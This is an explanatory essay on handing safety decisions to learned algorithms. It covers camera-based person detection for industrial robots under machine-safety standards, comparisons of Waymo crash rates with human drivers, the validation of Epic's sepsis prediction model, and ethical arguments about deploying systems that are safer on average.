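# Delegating Safety Decisions to Learned Algorithms: Ethics, Proof and Acceptance among Workers and Users

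## What does it mean to hand a safety decision to a learned algorithm?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems now decide when a driverless car brakes and when a factory robot stops for the person beside it, and they warn hospital staff that a patient may be getting worse. Delegating a safety decision means letting the system make and carry out a choice that affects someone's physical safety without a person approving it. Philosophers disagree about when this is permissible. Engineers disagree about what would show that a system is good enough, and the people who work and walk beside the machines do not always accept the engineers' judgment.

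### One robot arm, two ways to stop it

An industrial robot arm in a hall where people move about freely can injure them, so it has to stop when someone comes close. The older way to do this is with a light curtain, a row of light beams across the approach, and a fixed rule that stops the arm if anything breaks a beam. The rule does not distinguish between a person, a cardboard box and a driverless cart. This makes it easy to check, but it also means that every cart that crosses the beams halts production.

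*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the newer way, built at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich. Three ceiling cameras watch the area around the arm, and a trained network marks the people and carts in each image. The arm stops for a person but keeps moving for a cart. According to the institute's project page, *PROTECT*, the arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when someone enters a middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. A conventional motion detector runs alongside the network as a fallback.

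The light curtain follows a rule that an engineer set in advance, to stop when something breaks a beam, whereas the camera system relies on a network to classify, many times a second, whether the shape in front of it is a person.

### How engineers grade a safety function

Both designs perform a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk to people and whose failure raises that risk. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that limits how often such a function may fail dangerously and then proves that the limit is met. The central standard for machine controls, ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Machine Safety* (2026), give the bounds for each level, and the right-hand column below converts them into years of nonstop running.

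| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of nonstop running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | about 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | about 38 to 114 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | about 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | about 1,140 to 11,400 |

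People often call these figures probabilities. The 2023 edition of the standard calls them average frequencies, but the new name changes nothing technical, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers. The performance level applies to the whole chain from sensor through logic to the part that stops the motion, so an excellent network connected to a worn brake does not reach level d.

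Level d matters most for the arm. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 robot standards make it the default for a protective stop, which a curtain or camera triggers. The 2011 versions required level d for nearly every safety-related control function. The new ones set a default for each function, and a designer can depart from it after a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, usually need only level b.

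### Why a learned system fits the scheme badly

The grading scheme suits parts that wear out. A manufacturer collects failure data for each sensor, relay and valve, allows for the faults that self-tests catch, and adds up the failure frequencies. Software does not wear out, and its faults are what ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), calls systematic failures. A definite cause produces these failures every time, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes them. Engineers know a good deal about avoiding them in ordinary software, but nearly all of that knowledge starts from a written specification, against which people review and test the code.

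ISO 13849-1 now requires a written specification for every safety function. It must include the event that triggers the function, the required reaction and the time allowed for it. The curtain's trigger can be described in one line. The cameras' trigger is "a person is in the zone", which nobody can define in terms of pixels. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where a full specification is impossible. They treat the training data as the specification. They also write down an operating domain, the conditions for which the system is meant, with entries such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The operating domain narrows the problem a good deal, but it doesn't define what a person looks like.

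If the data are the specification, a gap in the data is a gap in the specification, and no reviewer will find it by reading. Most image collections show people standing or walking upright. The Munich team found that detectors could miss a worker who was crouching to tie a shoe or mostly hidden behind a box they were carrying, and they warn that fire-protection suits could cause the same problem. On a test set deliberately filled with hard cases, the network missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about one in four. This result shows where the misses cluster, but it doesn't estimate how often the network would miss someone on an ordinary shift.

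The team's next step with that number shows how awkward the fit is. Their target was performance level b, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A miss rate of 0.2518 raised to the ninth power is about four in a million, so combining nine consecutive images would meet the target if the two figures were comparable. However, the miss rate is per person per image and the limit is per hour. With a four-in-a-million chance of nine straight misses each time someone approached, three approaches an hour would already break the limit. The larger problem is that the multiplication holds only if the nine misses are independent, a condition that Kurzidem and colleagues state themselves, but a worker tying a shoe looks much the same in the ninth image as in the first. The target was also less strict than the default for a protective stop, which is level d and allows at most a tenth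 as many dangerous failures per hour.

Failures of this sort also repeat in every copy. A worn relay fails in one robot cell on one day, but a network that cannot detect crouching people misses them in every cell that runs the same parameters, from the day of installation. A second identical network added as a backup will miss them too. If a thousand cells run nonstop at the maximum failure rate allowed for level d, we would expect about nine dangerous failures a year, scattered over sites and months. With a shared blind spot, there may be none for a long while and then a cluster when several plants issue the same new protective suit. Ordinary software bugs spread in the same way, and a correction reaches every copy as quickly as the fault did. But retraining changes the network, and ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement of a model undermines the earlier testing because the behaviour drifts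 away from what the testers examined.

Learned systems fit poorly with machine safety standards because two images that any person would call the same can get different outputs, and nobody can list in advance which ones. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor thesis written with the Swedish research institute RISE, gives a common but less convincing explanation, which is that the standards assume deterministic behaviour while learned systems are probabilistic. The standards do assume this, but a network with frozen parameters will normally give the same output each time it processes the same image.

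### Risk, uncertainty and harm

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) adapt a definition from general safety engineering that covers this problem: safety is the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people passes some threshold. The arm striking a worker is a harm, but stopping needlessly for a cart only loses the factory money. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the odds are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the odds that more knowledge could in principle remove.

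Ordinary training deals only with risk. Write h for the learned function, x for an input, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Training looks for the h that makes the average loss over m examples as small as possible:

R(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Varshney and Alemzadeh identify several ways a low average loss can hide a hazard. The training examples may come from different conditions than those in which the system is used, as when a detector trained on street scenes is installed in a foundry. Or they may come from the right conditions but include almost no rare cases, so the output in those cases depends on assumptions built into the model and hardly at all on evidence. Even with good examples, the average can mislead because it describes the long run, while any one worker encounters the machine a limited number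 of times. The loss is also usually an abstract distance between prediction and truth, which can count missing a person and detecting one who isn't there as equally bad.

Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that a probability can express any uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction, and for the robot arm they seem right to. An engineer could estimate the probability that the network misses a worker in an unfamiliar suit, but the estimate would rest on the engineer's judgement, and a performance level is supposed to have a firmer basis.

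### Where the learned part sits

Some uses of AI near a dangerous machine don't give a learned system control over stopping the machine. TR 5469 distinguishes three roles for AI, and the same arm can illustrate all three.

- **Inside the safety function.** The camera network decides whether a person is present, and if it is wrong the arm does not stop.
- **Controlling a machine that a conventional function guards.** A learned planner chooses the arm's movements while a light curtain, with nothing learned in it, can still halt them. How much safety such a guard can supply is a question about its design.
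- **Helping to design the function.** Engineers use an AI tool to write or check the curtain's control logic, and the tool is gone by the time the arm runs. The danger is a flaw that it leaves behind.

The report then divides uses of AI more finely, by their effect on the safety function. Level A1 covers AI inside a safety-related system where automated decisions are possible, and A2 covers AI in such a system that makes no automated decisions, like AI that runs diagnostics. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI in development tools. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and D covers AI that engineers have isolated so that it cannot. Level C is easy to overlook, but a planner that swings the arm towards people more often makes the curtain trip more often, which creates more occasions when a failed curtain would leave people unprotected.

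TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. A planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the same three roles into requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues called TS 22440 the most promising upcoming standard but said it was not yet usable. The software chapter of the current ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI, and according to TR 5469, some safety standards forbid AI outright.

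### How much is handed over

AI systems with the same role can differ in how far a person can still intervene. On a rough scale of three degrees, the system may advise and leave the action to a person, act unless someone overrides it, or act alone. Strictly speaking, only the last two are delegation.

A hospital warning system usually advises staff by computing a score from a patient's records and alerting a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. But if staff come to rely on the alerts, they may not take a second look at a patient who doesn't trigger one, and the system has then in effect made a decision that nobody approved.

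A warehouse robot that carries shelves or bins can sit at two places on the scale, depending on which of its decisions is in question. It picks its own route and slows for people, and a worker nearby can press a stop button. Its choice of route belongs in the middle of the scale, because the worker has time to override it. The worker has almost no chance to intervene when a collision is half a second away, since someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time. Varshney and Alemzadeh note more generally that handing doubtful cases to a human works only where there is time, and that when a decision must be made in milliseconds, the only fallback is an automatic one that brings operations to a reasonable stop.

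A driverless car with nobody at the wheel acts alone when it brakes. Cars that share control with a driver are one step lower in delegation, but they can end up acting alone too. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the crash of a Tesla in Florida in May 2016 that killed its driver, Joshua Brown. The car was on Autopilot, a feature that required the driver to stay engaged, and it did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system could not identify the crossing lorry and that its design let drivers disengage for long periods. A car that was meant to act unless overridden was therefore acting alone for long stretches. Dobbe argues more broadly, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machine, people and institutions, not of any single component. The degree of delegation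 also depends on that whole arrangement, so it cannot be reliably judged from the manual.

### Who is exposed

Users, workers and bystanders all bear the risk. Users, such as passengers in a driverless taxi, benefit directly and can decline the ride, but once the car is moving they can do little except ask it to stop. Workers share a floor with the machine because their job requires it. They may have training, a stop button and sometimes a say in how the employer sets things up, but avoiding the risk can mean giving up the job. Bystanders neither use the system nor work with it. A pedestrian at a crossing did not choose the car's software, may not know it is there, and can only move out of the car's way.

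Hospital patients do not fit neatly into any of these groups. They stand to benefit from the warning system as users would, but the clinician operates it and patients often do not know it exists, so they have about as little choice in its use as bystanders.

Machine safety standards were developed with workers in mind. ISO 13849-1 lists employers, employees, service providers and consumers among those its level of safety can affect, but not bystanders. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for robot cells, excludes hazards that arise when the public has access. The performance level of a protective stop therefore applies to people inside the factory. Comparable protection for pedestrians has to come from other rules, chiefly those on vehicles.

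## Are learned systems safer than the people they replace?

Waymo's driverless taxis are very probably safer than the drivers they replace on ordinary streets in a few American cities. Waymo publishes how far its taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so outsiders can work out how often they crash. Other makers of driverless cars publish little or no such data. In hospitals, warning systems work alongside doctors and nurses rather than replacing them, so the comparison is slightly different, and the record is much more mixed.

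### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an outside comparison of automated vehicles and human drivers in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles have had to file with the federal road safety regulator since 2021. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers don't report such scrapes, so the researchers kept only the kind of crash that would end up in police records.

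The researchers merged duplicates among the 1,692 filings for July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 separate incidents. They dropped 239 because the automation was not engaged, the incident happened off the public road, or it did not count as a crash. They dropped two more because the descriptions were unusable. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. A person who complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. If two of the three researchers agreed on a case, their answer stood, and all three discussed the rest. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the maybes to be cautious.

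Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of the 89 there was no human driver in the car. Over the same years, human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements. Both sides leave out freeways. The rates per million miles are:

Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06

Reduction: 1 − 1.28/4.06 = 0.68, or 68%

Chance could have made the count of 64 somewhat higher or lower. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 8 crashes here. The exact 95% interval runs from 49 to 82 crashes, which means a reduction of about 60% to 76%. Teoh and colleagues report almost the same interval. It covers only chance in the Waymo count, not mistakes in sorting the reports or a human benchmark that does not match the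 streets where Waymo drives.

The cities differ a lot. The last column below repeats the interval calculation for each one.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Range from chance in the Waymo count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
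| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from two crashes in Austin. The San Francisco result is weak despite 16 million miles, which may be partly due to the benchmark. The human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. The official estimate of human mileage there also rose from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion between 2023 and 2024, which lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03. The authors suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result, because the reduction is still 67% when we weight the human rates by where Waymo drove.

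How the researchers sorted the crashes matters more. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 marked as a definite yes would give 0.5. For the Waymo and human rates to be equal, the researchers would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 crashes they marked as no. That seems unlikely, but a smaller error is quite possible. They also looked for signs of police involvement, and found them in 68% of the yeses, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Those shares add up to about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers kept, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that they had, if anything, counted too many. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless crashes, the count would be about 83, and the rate would be about 59% below the human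 one. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because police involvement does not always lead to a crash report.

### Waymo's own count, and the insurers'

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure rests on small numbers, with roughly 58 such crashes expected and 3 observed. In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and put the number of people spared an injury at 841 or more. That number is the difference between an observed count and an estimate of what would have happened with human drivers, so it is only as reliable as the estimate.

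Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, also found 81% fewer injury crashes, based on 14 Waymo cases. The two analyses reach similar reductions from quite different crash rates. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS study reports 0.28 and 1.49.

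We can learn little about deaths from either analysis. The IIHS data contain no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of recording none. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately, and establishing a fatal crash rate before deployment would be even harder.

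Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, third parties made nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which is 88% and 92% below the rates for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. With only two injury claims against about 25 expected, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so a car that other drivers often hit would still do well on this measure.

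### The kinds of crash that remain

Other vehicles tend to run into Waymo's cars more than the reverse. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that a Waymo car had hit another vehicle from behind only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven vehicles, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars caused rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, we would expect this rate to be higher than the human one, and there is no sign of that. The study found no improvement for cyclists, with three crashes and a rate slightly above the human one. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where its benchmark predicts 65.

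Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison does not require mileage data, so he could include every company that files crash reports. He used a language model to sort the written descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the mix for 2021 to 2024. Two kinds made up a much smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers, whichever definition of a reportable crash he used. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, and for single-vehicle crashes it was 19% to 56%.

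Shares always add up to 100%, so a smaller share of one kind of crash does not necessarily mean fewer crashes of that kind. In this case, Waymo's per-mile figures also indicate fewer crashes, with 15 injury crashes at intersections compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The language model also misclassified some crashes, matching the federal categories for crash type only 74% of the time. When Jang corrected the single-vehicle result for these errors, the difference grew. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the federal data have no matching field to check it against.

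### Which way the comparisons lean

Every comparison of this sort combines two sets of records collected for different purposes, and the mismatches between them don't all favour the machines.

Human drivers leave around half of all their crashes unreported, and around a third of those with injuries, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary for the public. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against Waymo unless the analyst corrects for it. The IIHS team does this with its "reasonable person" test. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit these particular cities, but no plausible value would reverse the result.

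Location can make a bigger difference. Crash rates are generally higher in the dense parts of a city, so a benchmark that includes the suburbs understates the risk on the streets where robotaxis do much of their driving. This also makes Waymo's cars look worse by comparison, so the company weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. The effect is large in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, or about 1.9 after allowing for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and about 64% below the adjusted figure from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but the 90% figure should be quoted only with the benchmark it depends on.

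Differences in road type can bias the comparison for or against Waymo. Both analyses exclude freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Including them would have lowered the human rate and made Waymo look worse. The remaining human miles, however, still include faster roads than Waymo's. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS study, but none of Waymo's, happened where the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour. Faster crashes do more damage, so this difference probably makes Waymo look better in comparisons of severity.

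Empty cars also make Waymo's injury rate look better. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. In Jang's data for all driverless operators, 28% of the more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This is a good reply, and it makes the airbag figure more trustworthy than the injury figure.

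The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. The benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe". The average is the right benchmark for judging what happens when robotaxis replace today's traffic. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. When the insurance study compared Waymo with only the newest human-driven cars, it still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so old cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

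### What a crash rate leaves out

The crash comparisons leave out dangers that involve no collision. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for two minutes in early March 2026, and that the company's cars had repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin. A patient can die because an ambulance was delayed, or a car can strand its passengers in a flooded street, without adding to the crash count. Rates per million miles for events like these would be useful.

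The figures could also miss a fault that every car shares. The intervals above assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for a fleet in its normal state but not if a new software version has a blind spot. The whole fleet would share that blind spot, as would robot cells running the same network. Waymo's figures pool all software versions since the service began. The company says, correctly, that splitting them up would leave too little data for firm conclusions, but pooling makes a long good record weaker evidence about this month's software than the mileage suggests. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so a bad release could do a good deal of harm before it showed up in a running total of 271 million miles.

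Crash rates per mile also don't reflect the total number of miles driven. Robotaxis reduce crashes when they replace car journeys, but they add traffic when they replace walks and bus rides or drive empty between customers. On the IIHS figures, replacing a human-driven mile removes 0.68 of that mile's crash risk and each extra robotaxi mile adds 0.32, so the benefit would disappear only if the service added more than about two extra miles for every one it replaced.

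### Why other makers cannot borrow the result

The federal reports cover Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and several other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, against Waymo's 64, but Cruise's published mileage was not enough to calculate a crash rate. Cruise's mix of crashes looks a little worse than Waymo's. Its cars were probably or possibly the main contributor in 22% of cases, against 16% for Waymo, and a larger share of its crashes were side-on collisions. Some of this difference may reflect where the companies drove, since most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

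A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the one company whose record we can measure is unlikely to be typical. The law could fix this by requiring companies to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want it reported by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the current data collection system could not keep track of a large expansion.

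Even Waymo's own record does not transfer automatically to its next city. Jang's paper on insurance pricing addresses the practical problem of setting a price for Miami based on the record in Phoenix. Actuaries use a credibility weight, between 0 and 1, to set how far to trust a place's own claims history over the average for similar places. For the four cities with the most Waymo driving, Jang's weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even there the local record deserves less than half the weight. A new city has no local record, and each software release changes the risk being insured. If that much caution is right for the same company's next city, a different company with different sensors and software should be judged on its own record.

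### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals widely adopted a learned warning system for sepsis before outsiders had tested it properly. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

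Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, about two thirds, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

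The gap came mostly from how sepsis and its onset were defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. A model trained on such data partly learns to detect that a doctor is already worried. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it addressed a question of little use to hospitals. With robotaxis, by contrast, the outside analysis broadly agreed with the company.

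Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that the new version was clearly better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals, so one site's result may not hold at another. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

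It is also still unclear how much the model adds to a doctor's own judgement. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at a Boston health system without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before anyone had ordered a lactate test. Clinicians often order this blood test because they suspect sepsis. There was no comparable drop when they kept only the scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

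Accuracy is only a step towards the real aim, which is fewer deaths. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a before-and-after comparison at one health system, found that 1.21% of inpatients died once staff could see Epic's scores, against 1.82% expected without them, a fall of a third in deaths from all causes. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the whole fall, and something else had probably changed as well. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a similar weakness in an earlier study of a different learned system. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often, but staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are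 more obviously ill.

Better evidence exists for a much simpler alert, which uses a fixed score based on three bedside signs and no learned model. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomised the dates on which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia switched on the alert, in a trial with 60,055 patients. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell compared with no screening, as HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported. The trial supports prompting staff to look for sepsis, but a hospital that buys a learned model still needs evidence that the model does better than the simple score.

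## If a learned system is safer on average, should it be used?

If a learned system lowers the risk for everyone it affects, there is a strong case for using it, and waiting for a better one can lead to deaths. A lower average risk is a weaker argument, because a few people may be in more danger than before even if most are much safer. The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison, such as which drivers we compare a self-driving car with. Philosophers and policy researchers have developed the argument furthest for cars.

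### The argument from lives saved

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that selling driverless cars is wrong until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal afterwards. They reason that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because travel requires it, and supports drink-driving laws because travel doesn't require drunk drivers. Once a car can drive itself with less danger to third parties than a person would pose, anyone who chooses to drive adds an unnecessary danger and is morally in the same position as a drunk driver.

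They expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. Someone hurt by a driver who had switched off a safer automatic system could sue the driver for negligence, or the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. They think a ban would probably begin with new cars, because owners keep their cars for about a decade.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "adds avoidable risk" to "should be illegal". Governments tolerate a lot of avoidable risk on the roads, since almost any speed limit could be lower. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that compulsory speed limiters would also save many lives and have little public support. They reply that drivers see a limiter as a loss, but a self-driving system as an improvement to the car. This may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why driving by hand is wrong and driving without a limiter isn't. People who enjoy driving would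 also see a ban on it as a loss.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister, held in 2017 that introducing automated driving may be ethically required if it would prevent harm. But it also held that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify forcing people to use it. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," the panel wrote. In its summary, iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents, which is stronger than the panel's own wording.

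### What the RAND model assumes

A less drastic version of the argument concerns timing. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the research institute RAND's model of American road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the rates at which driverless cars improve and spread, which the model does not forecast. The user also specifies the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, how driverless cars affect the amount people travel, and whether cars already sold can receive upgrades.

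RAND researchers compared releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under 500 combinations of assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long run in every one. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these combinations in detail.

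| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | None needed |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation shows which assumptions carry the result. In any year:

Lives saved = deaths expected without the cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

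A simplified calculation assumes that "nearly perfect" means 90% safer, that adoption and improvement are linear, and that expected annual road deaths without the technology stay constant. By 2070, early release would then have saved as many lives as would otherwise be lost on the roads in 21 years, and late release as many as in 10.8 years. The ratio is 1.94, close to RAND's 1.90, so the simplification changes the result little.

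Only about 7% of the deaths prevented by early release are prevented before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The other 93% are prevented because the slow process of adoption started 20 years sooner. The cars' safety on the day of release therefore hardly affects the total. If they started out 10% more dangerous than human drivers and still became 90% safer by 2035, the total would fall only from 21 years' worth of deaths to 20.9. The same reasoning supports releasing cars known to be more dangerous than human drivers, a possibility that RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already raised. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that such a policy endangers today's road users for the benefit of later ones, and that the benefit may never arrive.

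The length of the delay matters far more. In the rough calculation, waiting for a car that is 90% safer would break even if the wait lasted about six years instead of 20. Kalra and Groves recognise this in the abstract of their full RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. They write that waiting might do little harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they call this implausible.

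It now looks less implausible. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and about 39 million in three cities in 2024, according to figures collected by IIHS. The 2024 total was only about one in every 80,000 miles driven in the United States, but by then the cars were crashing much less often than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence comes from a few cities and covers crashes more than deaths, so it doesn't prove that a nearly perfect car was six years away. It does show that a company can make its cars much safer than human drivers with a small fleet, before ordinary buyers can get one. RAND's other point stands, since in every year that a safer car is available but rare, people die who could have been saved.

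Early release could also backfire, because, as Kalra said, a backlash against a crash might halt the industry. She said the right moment is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Given the totals in the table, early release still has the better expected outcome unless it has more than a 47% chance of ending the industry for good, assuming that late release carries no such risk. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the report.

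### A town with a hundred road deaths

The total number of deaths does not show who dies. Imagine a town of a million people with 100 road deaths a year, which is close to the American rate. A learned fleet replaces the human drivers, and deaths fall to 60. Of those 60, 45 would have died anyway, and 15 would have lived if people had still been driving, perhaps because the software misjudges situations that a person handles easily. The fleet therefore saves 55 people and kills 15 others.

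If the test is total harm, the fleet should clearly be used, because 40 fewer people die each year. It also meets the Ethics Commission's main condition for a licence, a "positive balance of risks", meaning that it causes less harm than human driving would. The Commission accepted that some technically unavoidable danger would remain.

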